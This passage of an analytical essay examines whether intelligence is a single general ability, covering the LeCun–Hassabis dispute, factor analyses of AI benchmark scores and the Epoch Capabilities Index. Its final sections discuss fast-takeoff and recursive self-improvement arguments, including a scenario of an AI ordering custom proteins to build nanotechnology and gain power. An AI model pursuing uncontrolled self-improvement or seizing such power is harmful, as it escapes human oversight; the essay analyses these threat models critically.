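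Brain size is another example. Alexander puts its correlation with intelligence among people at about 0.2, which would account for only 4% of the variation. But he also cites research by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and others suggesting that an animal's general mental ability depends largely on its number of neurons, and perhaps also on the length of its childhood. A trait that explains very little of the variation among people could therefore still explain much of the difference between species.

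Abilities that rise together within a group can even trade off between groups. Among cars of the same model, one with a well-maintained engine will probably be both faster and better at towing than one with a worn engine. But a sports car is faster than a tractor and worse at towing. So human g is weak evidence that species, let alone machines, fall along a single scale.

Evidence about species has to come from comparing them directly. Alexander thinks people outperform chimpanzees, chimpanzees outperform cows, and cows outperform frogs on a wide range of mental tasks, with exceptions for instincts such as birds' navigation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think abilities correlate only weakly between species. This disagreement is hard to settle because researchers can't give frogs and cows the same tests.

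### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

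Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he claimed that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He thinks such a system can in theory learn anything computable if it also has enough data.

LeCun set out his side in a February 2026 paper with Goldfeder and two other co-authors. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, but their main reply is that it wouldn't matter if it were. They argue that people, with limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they don't notice those they can't handle.

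This is a good reply to the argument from Turing machines. A person with a pencil and enough paper could, in principle, carry out every step of a chess program. But a cheap processor can do a billion steps in about a second, while a person doing one step per second would need almost 32 years. An ordinary laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody would call it generally intelligent before it has any software.

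Their own argument from chess is weaker. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, isn't good at chess, because a program that easily beats him is not particularly hard to write. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun makes the same point with a $30 gadget that beats people at chess. He said on the podcast that people lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

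The gadget shows that people are far from the best possible chess players. But generality in the breadth sense depends on how many different things someone can learn to do, so a person who is mediocre at a thousand tasks is still much more general than a machine that is superb at one. Carlsen, unlike the gadget, could also learn to drive. Hassabis made a related point, that it's amazing people could invent chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

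Much of the dispute is therefore about what the word "general" means. Both sides agree that people can't learn to do everything well and that computers beat them at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is roughly what most people mean when they call human intelligence general. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun calls part of the disagreement "a question of vocabulary". He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, so his objection to the word "general" is no reason to expect AI to stay narrow.

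Goldfeder and colleagues answer the charge of quibbling by arguing that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field. If researchers think people are general, they may aim only to imitate people and neglect useful things that people can't do. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure such a system by how fast it learns new skills. This is close to the learning sense of general intelligence. They deliberately leave open which tasks count as useful.

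Part of the disagreement is about engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform broad ones, and they write that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. With a fixed amount of computing power, training on unrelated tasks can make a system worse at each of them. But they accept that a broad system could match the specialists if it developed specialised parts. That system would still be one product that did both jobs, so specialisation inside a system doesn't rule out broad systems.

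### Flight, diving and culture

Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. The best evidence against this is what people have done outside that range. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale, although their ancestors evolved to do neither and rarely built anything more complicated than a spear.

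Designing a submarine probably uses abilities that helped our ancestors survive, such as planning, tool use and spatial reasoning. But if that makes building submarines a task people evolved to address, the range of such tasks is so wide that calling human intelligence specialised tells us very little.

The supplement doesn't claim that people are universal. It says there is no mature theory of how generality works, but suggests that part of the explanation is learning things in a form that can be reused. For example, Alice might learn a new town by memorising the route to each shop, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited.

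A rival explanation for aircraft and submarines, famously defended by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, is that they are mainly the product of culture. No individual could work out from nothing how to smelt metal, refine fuel and design a wing. People with brains much like ours lived for more than a hundred thousand years without building an aircraft, so a clever brain can't be enough. Later generations could build one because of the knowledge they inherited. Alexander similarly writes that reading and writing let people "write down training data for each other".

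Small differences in how well a species passes on knowledge could have very large effects. Suppose each generation invents 10 useful techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The number of known techniques levels off at the number of inventions per generation divided by the share lost, which is 20 if half survives each time and 1,000 if 99% survives. The second population has fifty times as many techniques, even though its members are no more inventive. The enormous gap between human and chimpanzee technology therefore doesn't show an equally large gap in individual problem-solving.

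Culture can't be the whole explanation, though. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has people to learn from, but it still doesn't learn engineering. For culture to build up, people need an unusual ability to learn from one another. They also need to be able to learn about things their ancestors never saw, such as metals and engines. That ability to learn may be broad without being the same as skill at solving a new problem alone.

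The cultural explanation makes it harder to predict what a more intelligent machine could do by itself. A language model can draw on centuries of accumulated knowledge because it trains on a large part of what people have written down. But much of culture is unwritten. An apprentice welder, for example, learns partly by watching someone else's hands and by ruining a few joints, experience that a model trained on welding manuals lacks.

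## Do AI systems' abilities rise and fall together?

AI systems' abilities mostly rise and fall together. When researchers give many AI models the same tests, the models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, as people do. This is not strong evidence for a single underlying ability, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and that alone can produce an almost perfect correlation between two unrelated skills.

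### How a table of scores becomes one number

Researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard set of test questions). They usually rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 1, so a table with five benchmarks has a total variance of 5.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone could increase the variance. If the first component's variance is 4.5, it "explains" 4.5/5, or 90%, of the total. The second component is the most variable weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first. Factor analysis is similar, but it is meant to separate what the tests have in common from what is peculiar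 to each one, including luck.

If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the variance. With r at 0.5, this is 75% for two benchmarks, 60% for five and 51% for forty. Even two completely unrelated benchmarks give 50%. So a percentage means little without the number of benchmarks, and 90% on five benchmarks doesn't show that machines have a more general intelligence than people, whose test batteries typically give 40 to 60%.

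Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many components are real. They shuffle the scores within each column, which removes any connection between the tests, then rerun the analysis, and they repeat this many times. They keep a component only if it is larger than the matching component from nearly all of the shuffled tables.

### One factor, two or three

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three. The ADeLe Team, researchers who develop a rival way of measuring AI abilities, lists these as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance. They thought this factor reflected achievement more than intelligence, because it looked like acquired knowledge and they found little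 sign that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

Later work has mostly found one large factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance and had a correlation of more than 0.76 with every benchmark.

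*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a second dimension. The first component gave positive weight to the benchmarks that mattered most and captured about half of the variance, less than in the other studies but over many more benchmarks. The second component was of borderline significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Most models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the most similar models, which may have strengthened any existing pattern.

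AI systems that do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on other kinds. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. (Epoch AI's account of its method reverses these two figures and counts 15 benchmarks, but it also says correlations are "nearly as high" across categories, which fits only the order given here.) If each category depended on a separate ability, and nothing else connected them, the correlation between categories should be close to zero.

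### Newer models are better at everything

Something else does connect them. Suppose three generations of models average 20, 50 and 80 on each of two skills. Every generation has four models, which are 5 points above or below its average on each skill, in every possible combination:

| Generation | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15, 15 | 15, 25 | 25, 15 | 25, 25 |
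| Second | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
| Third | 75, 75 | 75, 85 | 85, 75 | 85, 85 |

Within any generation, the correlation between the two skills is 0, so a model that is good at the first is no more likely than the others to be good at the second.

Pooling all twelve models gives a very different result. The differences between generations give each skill a variance of 600, which is the average of 30², 0 and 30². The differences within generations add 25, for a total of 625. The covariance, which measures how much the two skills move together, is 600, because the differences within generations cancel out. The correlation is 600/625, or 0.96, and the first component explains 98% of the variance. The developer could have produced this table by having two teams work independently, each improving one skill.

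Real score tables include models released years apart. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to show higher correlations when the models tested have a wide range of release dates. Its example is a test by the research organisation METR, with results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any test, and including such pairs raises the correlation between tests.

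### Removing date, size and ancestry

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the effect of time directly. The study covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 19 of the models had scores on all five benchmarks in the main analysis: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component explained 90% of the variance.

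Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. All ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance, which matches the formula above, (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5. So models that were good for their date on one benchmark tended to be good for their date on the others. This is fairly good evidence that release date isn't the whole explanation. But 19 models is a small sample, and a straight line can't fully remove a trend that speeds up or slows down.

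Some of the paper's counts are wrong. It reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks make only 15 pairs. The 28 come from a different list of eight benchmarks. It also mentions 15 correlations among five benchmarks, which make only 10 pairs. These errors don't affect the 77%, but the two lists give rather different results. The weakest correlation among the eight benchmarks is 0.42, while among the six, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correlate at only 0.04.

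Developers also release large and small models at about the same time, and the large ones are usually better at everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) controlled for size, measured by a model's number of parameters (roughly, its adjustable weights). Kearns used data from a public leaderboard on 4,395 models and 19 sets of questions, with tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between scores on different sets from 0.64 to 0.48.

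Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a stand-in for size. This seems too strong, because an average correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. Kearns's other argument is that a dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the tests shared, split into factors of 41%, 36% and 14% in a model that included size. But that model also rescaled the scores, and rescaling them without including size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). So the rescaling probably caused the split, with little contribution from size.

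The 0.48 figure may also be too high. Two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text, so adjusting for size doesn't remove the effect of longer training.

Shared ancestry is harder to deal with. Anyone can take an existing model, fine-tune it or merge it with another, and submit the result to a leaderboard. If people submit 200 versions of one strong model and 200 of one weak model, the 400 rows contain little more information than two would. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tried to allow for this in a study of over 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. After they adjusted for who had submitted each model and how its developers had tuned it, the general factor still rose reliably with model size,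 while most of the benchmark factors hardly did.

Adjusting for the submitter makes it less likely that a few prolific contributors produced the result. It is only a partial control, because different people often submit versions of the same original model.

Hardy and colleagues also found skills that didn't rise and fall together. Models tuned to follow instructions in conversations did much better on the skills specific to an instruction-following test, but worse on those specific to MuSR, a test of "soft" reasoning. So a particular kind of training can help one skill and hurt another even when there is a strong general factor.

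These results also suggest caution about the top of a leaderboard, because the general factor is much better at separating strong models from weak ones than at picking the best. Ranking models by the adjusted general factor kept the overall order similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### Is the common factor getting weaker?

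The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from comparing models released in different periods. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance on the five main benchmarks. Among seven released between April and September 2024, it explained 77%. Krakauer also reports a later fall to 64%, but this figure is based on only four benchmarks and four models. With four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random.

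Krakauer's explanation is that until early 2024 every company followed the same approach, training bigger models on more data, so models differed mainly in how far their makers had taken it. Companies then began to specialise, some by tuning their models for code and others by training them to reason at length before answering.

Specialisation may explain the weaker correlations, but correlations would also weaken if models became more similar in general ability. Suppose models differ in general ability with a variance of 100, and each benchmark adds unrelated variation with a variance of 10. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 100/110, or 0.91, and the first component of five benchmarks explains 93% of the variance. If the next group of models is half as spread out in general ability, that variance falls to 25. The correlation drops to 25/35, or 0.71, and the first component explains 77%.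 The models are no more specialised than before, but the unrelated variation is now a larger share of the total.

The fall from 92% to 77% could easily be a ceiling effect. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and models have less room to differ as they approach 100%. Krakauer points out that a benchmark becomes useless for this kind of analysis once all the leading models are near the ceiling, but still treats the fall as a real divergence between models. With seven models in each group, I don't think anyone can tell whether the divergence is real.

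Krakauer's second argument for specialisation relies on a result that the method nearly guarantees. Once the first component is removed, seven of the ten correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. Krakauer takes this to mean that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But all five benchmarks have almost the same weight in the component, so each model's remaining scores add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on some benchmarks has to be below zero on others, and the average correlation has to be close to −1/4, whether or not there are real trade-offs.

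MATH and GPQA Diamond are still positively correlated, as are GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests that smaller groups of related skills lie underneath the general factor. But no second component passed parallel analysis in any sample large enough to test, and one factor dominates these benchmarks even after the "fall".

### What could the common factor be?

A common factor remains after controlling for release date and size. It could be an ability that all the tasks require, such as keeping track of a long argument, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

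One possible reason AI systems' abilities rise and fall together is that some developers spend more on training. Rich schools often have better orchestras, sports teams and exam results than poor ones because they can pay for a music teacher, a coach and smaller classes. A school can have both a good orchestra and a good football team even if musical ability doesn't help anyone play football. Similarly, a company with more computing power can train its models for longer on everything.

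Another explanation is that models learn from similar data. A large collection of internet text contains programs, proofs, recipes and medical advice, so a model that learns more from it will improve at all of them, even if it learns each one separately.

The last possibility is that developers work on every benchmark at once. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce about the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

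The two worlds lead to very different forecasts, though. In a deep world, AI systems that get better at mathematics should also get better at laboratory work, even if nobody has collected data on laboratory work. In a contingent world, they get better at laboratory work only if someone pays for that improvement and the data exist.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries might be stronger evidence, since they would need less of it if skills spread by themselves. But developers might buy such material even if skills spread well, because direct practice could still be the quickest way to improve. To settle the question, researchers need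 to train a model on one task and measure its performance on another, because correlations can't settle it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the high correlations between benchmarks to justify giving each model a single score. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks. It assumes that the score of a model m on a benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

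- C_m is the model's capability, which is the number the index reports.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

If α_b is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit below that difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and α values that best fit all the known scores. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one put the two benchmarks on the same scale, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

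The formula gives each model only one capability, so if there are really two, the only sign would be a poor fit. Epoch AI reports that the formula fits AI models well, but it fits poorly when people are included. Most people find the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmarks easy and do about as well as chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite. As long as every α is positive, the formula gives whoever has the higher capability the higher score on every benchmark, so no choice of numbers can put a person ahead on the puzzles and a model ahead on the science questions.

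A 2026 extension of the index estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one, and includes groups of people. Leading models rank above every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below human experts on abstract puzzles. The number four is tentative, because only 6% of the table contains actual scores. Repeated runs produced the same four abilities only after the modellers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill.

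Even when comparing only AI models, the units are a problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI with IQ. An IQ of 150 doesn't mean that someone is 50% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100, because the scale's zero point is a convention. The same is true of ECI, on which GPT-5 originally scored 2.7 and now scores 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale.

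The distances between models also depend partly on the choice of curve. On the S-shaped curve, going from 27% to 50% is one unit and going from 50% to 88% is two, but a different curve could fit the scores equally well. In practice this doesn't change much, since ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

The essay's more serious objection is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Suppose progress is slowing, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability, so that small improvements produce large jumps in score. If the analysis treated the narrow range as a wide one, progress would look steady. The formula can distinguish a narrow range from a wide one only under the assumption that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without this assumption, the scores rank the models by ability but don't measure the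 gaps between them.

ECI is therefore good evidence that one model is generally better than another at the kinds of task it includes, but much weaker evidence that capability is growing at a constant rate or speeding up. The essay suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both ECI and METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete may come from a flaw that the two measures share.

### Skills that no benchmark covers

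A factor analysis of AI models, like one of people, can't detect a skill that all of them have or all of them lack. The ADeLe Team gives this as a reason not to rely on factor analysis for AI, where the set of models changes every few months. For example, a skill could produce a factor in 2023, when only the best models had it, but not in 2026, when all models have it.

The ADeLe Team also thinks that saying language models have only one to three underlying abilities is inconsistent with calling them "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. I think the two claims are compatible. If every model is good at algebra and bad at reading clocks, and the better models are slightly better at both, one factor could explain nearly all the differences between models even though each is very jagged.

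The choice of benchmarks also matters, because most consist of tasks that a computer can present and score cheaply, and developers know which ones are popular and try to do well on them. A factor that accounts for scores on forty such benchmarks may be a good predictor of scores on a forty-first of the same kind.

There is some evidence that AI systems' abilities rise and fall together. Kearns predicted models' scores on each of the 19 sets of questions from their scores on the other 18, fitting the prediction to the weaker models and testing it on the strongest fifth. The average squared error was about a third of the error from using model size alone. But all 19 sets were multiple-choice text questions from the same collection, and the error was still about seventy times as large for the worst-predicted set as for the best-predicted one.

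Less familiar tests can give different results from standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models picture puzzles that require working out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on these had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. This is only a hint of a difference, because with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models' combined score on all of the study's tests also had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard average. On another test, which involved searching for tokens hidden in a grid of boxes, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information.

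Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into any model's training data, then checking whether it correlates with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. A test of how well models run a chemistry laboratory might correlate with existing benchmarks at 0.8 or at 0.1, and researchers would have to build the test and run it to find out.

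## Does a fast takeoff require intelligence to be a single quantity?

A fast takeoff doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires a machine that is good at improving AI and can make its successors even better at it. Several separate abilities could together make this possible, as long as gains in one lead to gains in the others and no missing ability holds them all back. This is easy to overlook because the best-known version of the argument uses one symbol for intelligence.

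### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

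Good's definition uses the breadth sense of general intelligence and doesn't mention a magnitude. His conclusion depends on only one of the many activities the definition covers, designing machines. But his argument does little to show how fast machines would improve. If each new machine took twenty years to build and was 1% better than the last, machines would keep improving without anything like an explosion.

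The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity* (2010) by assuming that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% better than the one before, the machines are more than a hundred times better after 49 improvements. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% better. Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. He also allows decades for the step from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman AI, so his argument could succeed without a fast takeoff.

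Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a more explicit model. As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thinks a fast or moderate one is likely. His equation is

dI/dt = O / R

- I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how quickly it is growing.
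- O is "optimisation power", the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system.
- R is "recalcitrance", the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence.

At first, people supply most of the effort. Bostrom calls the point at which the system starts to supply most of it the "crossover". After the crossover, a more intelligent system puts more skilled effort into its own improvement. Suppose that O is proportional to I, so that O = cI, and that R stays at a constant k. Then

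dI/dt = (c/k) × I

Intelligence now grows in proportion to its current level, so the growth is exponential. The solution is I = I₀ × e^((c/k)t), where I₀ is the starting level.

Exponential growth can still be slow. If c/k is 0.1 per year, intelligence doubles about every seven years. If c/k is 10 per year, it doubles about every 25 days. The equation is the same in both cases, so a forecaster needs evidence about c and k to say whether a takeoff will be fast.

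Bostrom also considers a case in which improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, so that R = 1/I. As *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* shows, the equation becomes dI/dt = cI², and intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the figures for Bostrom's example. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and would be infinite at 18 months. Physical limits would stop any real machine long before that point.

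These equations assume that intelligence has meaningful units, so the earlier problem of arbitrary scales applies to them too. Chalmers concedes that if intelligence explodes on one scale, there is almost certainly another on which it doesn't. For instance, if a score doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. But a forecaster can avoid such scales by predicting how many months will separate the first AI that matches a good human researcher from the first that does a year of a laboratory's research in a day.

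### Fodor's three kinds of intelligence

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor argues that Bostrom's case depends on switching between three conceptions of intelligence. The first is close to the breadth sense, with human cognitive tasks as the range. The second is the single-quantity sense. The third is skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal.

Fodor then asks how likely various parts of Bostrom's story are under each conception. The "superpowers" in the table are six abilities that Bostrom expects a superintelligence to acquire: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. The "absurd goals" are aims such as filling the universe with paperclips.

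| | All human cognitive tasks | A single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick takeoff | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes every row likely, and Fodor considers this fatal to the argument.

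The last two rows are about whether a takeoff would be dangerous, not whether it would happen. Fodor finds it very hard to believe that a machine able to ponder moral dilemmas and reflect on the meaning of life would remain devoted to making paperclips. One reader replied that high-functioning sociopaths are good at most human tasks but have very different attitudes to other people. This is reasonable, because a person can argue skillfully about ethics without caring about it.

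The top left entry matters most for the takeoff. If a quick takeoff were plausible for a machine with many separate abilities, the first column would contain both the takeoff and the superpowers, and Bostrom could get from one to the other without switching conceptions of intelligence. Fodor calls such a takeoff highly unlikely because, if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, there is no single I to put into Bostrom's equation. If intelligence is a single quantity, he thinks the equation may make sense, but a machine could have a great deal of that quantity and still be useless at designing AI.

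One reader of the essay called the single quantity "a red herring", since an AI could improve itself in several ways at once. Another pointed out that several variables can show runaway growth together if they reinforce one another. A third argued that if an AI is better than people at every cognitive task, then for any ability X it is also better at improving X and at getting better at improving X.

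Fodor replied that abilities might reinforce each other, but Bostrom doesn't argue for this, and they might just as well interfere with each other. With dozens of abilities, the interactions could become very complicated. Fodor also denied that being good at X makes a system good at improving X. For example, someone can be excellent at designing chess programs but weak at playing chess. He accepted that a superhuman AI would be better than people at designing AI, but not that exponential growth would follow.

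The chess example is correct but gives Fodor little support, because a takeoff requires skill at designing AI, not skill at chess, to improve itself. Chalmers had already restated the argument this way in 2010, in a section titled "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". His version needs only an ability G that amplifies itself and an ability H that people care about and that increases when G increases enough. For example, G might be programming and H might be some kind of reasoning.

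H doesn't even have to improve in the same machine. Chalmers points out that great designers might be good at creating happy systems without being happy themselves. Similarly, an AI that was bad at diagnosing diseases might be good at building one that diagnosed them well.

Fodor is still right that the burden of proof is on those who claim that the abilities used in AI research reinforce one another. Bostrom's equation gives no reason to think they do, and showing that they could is not evidence for the claim.

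### Two abilities that help each other

A small model can test whether exponential growth needs a single quantity. Let x be an AI's skill at writing code and y its skill at designing experiments. Better experiments reveal how to train better coders, and better code makes it possible to train better designers of experiments:

dx/dt = ay

dy/dt = bx

Neither skill contributes directly to its own growth, but differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²x/dt² = abx, and y satisfies the same equation. From any positive starting values, both skills grow exponentially, at a rate that approaches √(ab). If a is 0.04 and b is 0.09, both end up growing at 6% a year.

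The reader who brought up mutual reinforcement said it would work as long as all the "eigenvalues" were positive, which is a stricter condition than necessary. In this model, the eigenvalues are √(ab) and −√(ab), the growth rates of two particular mixtures of x and y. The skills run away even though one eigenvalue is negative, because the shrinking mixture soon becomes too small to matter.

Longer loops can also produce exponential growth. In 2008, at the start of his debate with Yudkowsky about takeoff speed, the economist Robin Hanson described a loop in which tools of type A help people improve type B, B helps with C, C with D, and D with A. If each link follows the equations above, the growth rate of a loop of four abilities is the fourth root of the product of the four link strengths. Making one link sixteen times weaker therefore only halves the growth rate. A loop with many members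 can still grow exponentially with some weak links, but not if any link has zero strength.

The model can also include Fodor's worry about interference. If better code made the AI worse at designing experiments, b would be negative, and the two skills would rise and fall in turn without runaway growth. More realistically, developers might find that training an AI harder on one skill damages another. The model can't show how common this is in AI research.

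The model also shows how a single quantity can appear without causing anything. With the numbers above, the weighted sum 3x + 2y grows at exactly 6% a year from the start. Someone who tracked only that sum would see one number growing in proportion to its size, as in Bostrom's equation, and might well call it "intelligence", but it is a summary of two skills that help each other. This is close to the mutualist explanation of people's test scores. Bostrom's I could be the same kind of summary.

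### When one ability holds back the rest

The loop model favors a takeoff because it lets an AI improve either skill without limit as long as the other keeps growing. Suppose instead that research needs both good ideas and experiments to test them, and that research speed equals the smaller of the two. The supply of ideas starts at 1 and doubles every year, while the capacity for experiments starts at 4 and grows by 5% a year.

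| Year | Ideas | Experiments | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Research speed doubles in each of the first two years, which looks like the start of an explosion. Its growth then settles at 5% a year, however good the ideas become. An observer who extrapolated the trend in the second year would overestimate research speed in the tenth year by a factor of more than 150.

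The result changes if ideas can partly make up for missing experiments, for instance because a cleverer researcher learns more from each one. If research speed is the square root of ideas times experiments, it grows by about 45% a year with the same inputs (the square root of 2 × 1.05 is about 1.45). If ideas could replace experiments completely, so that speed was the sum of the two, it would soon almost double each year. The three cases differ only in how well one ability substitutes for the other.

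So the takeoff argument depends on whether the abilities used in AI research reinforce one another, and whether the abilities that improve quickly can substitute for whatever improves slowly. Both could be true even if there are fifty separate abilities. Someone who believes in a single general intelligence could still reject the second, since even a very intelligent researcher sometimes has to wait for an experiment to finish.

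Fodor gives reasons to expect poor substitution in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, where a fast takeoff means one lasting days or hours. A superintelligence would need many subsystems, and getting them to work together would take trial and error. Some algorithms don't run much faster on more processors, because each step has to wait for the previous one. New technology requires physical experiments that faster thinking can't shorten, and often no computer can simulate them. Building factories and power supplies and getting permits could take years.

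A reader answered with a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, in which an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made proteins by post, and has built advanced nanotechnology a few days later. Fodor replied that a postal order would supply only a tiny amount of material, and that the AI would soon need its own laboratories.

Much of this exchange is about whether an AI could quickly gain power over the world, which is different from whether it could quickly improve itself. Laboratories and building permits matter a lot for new drugs and weapons, but most AI experiments are programs that run on computers. An AI that improved itself mainly by finding better algorithms could avoid many of the delays on Fodor's list. It would still need processors and electricity, and training a new model takes weeks or months.

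### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level. He still thinks an intelligence explosion is improbable. In such an explosion, self-improvement would produce accelerating growth until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary, so he wants strong evidence for it.

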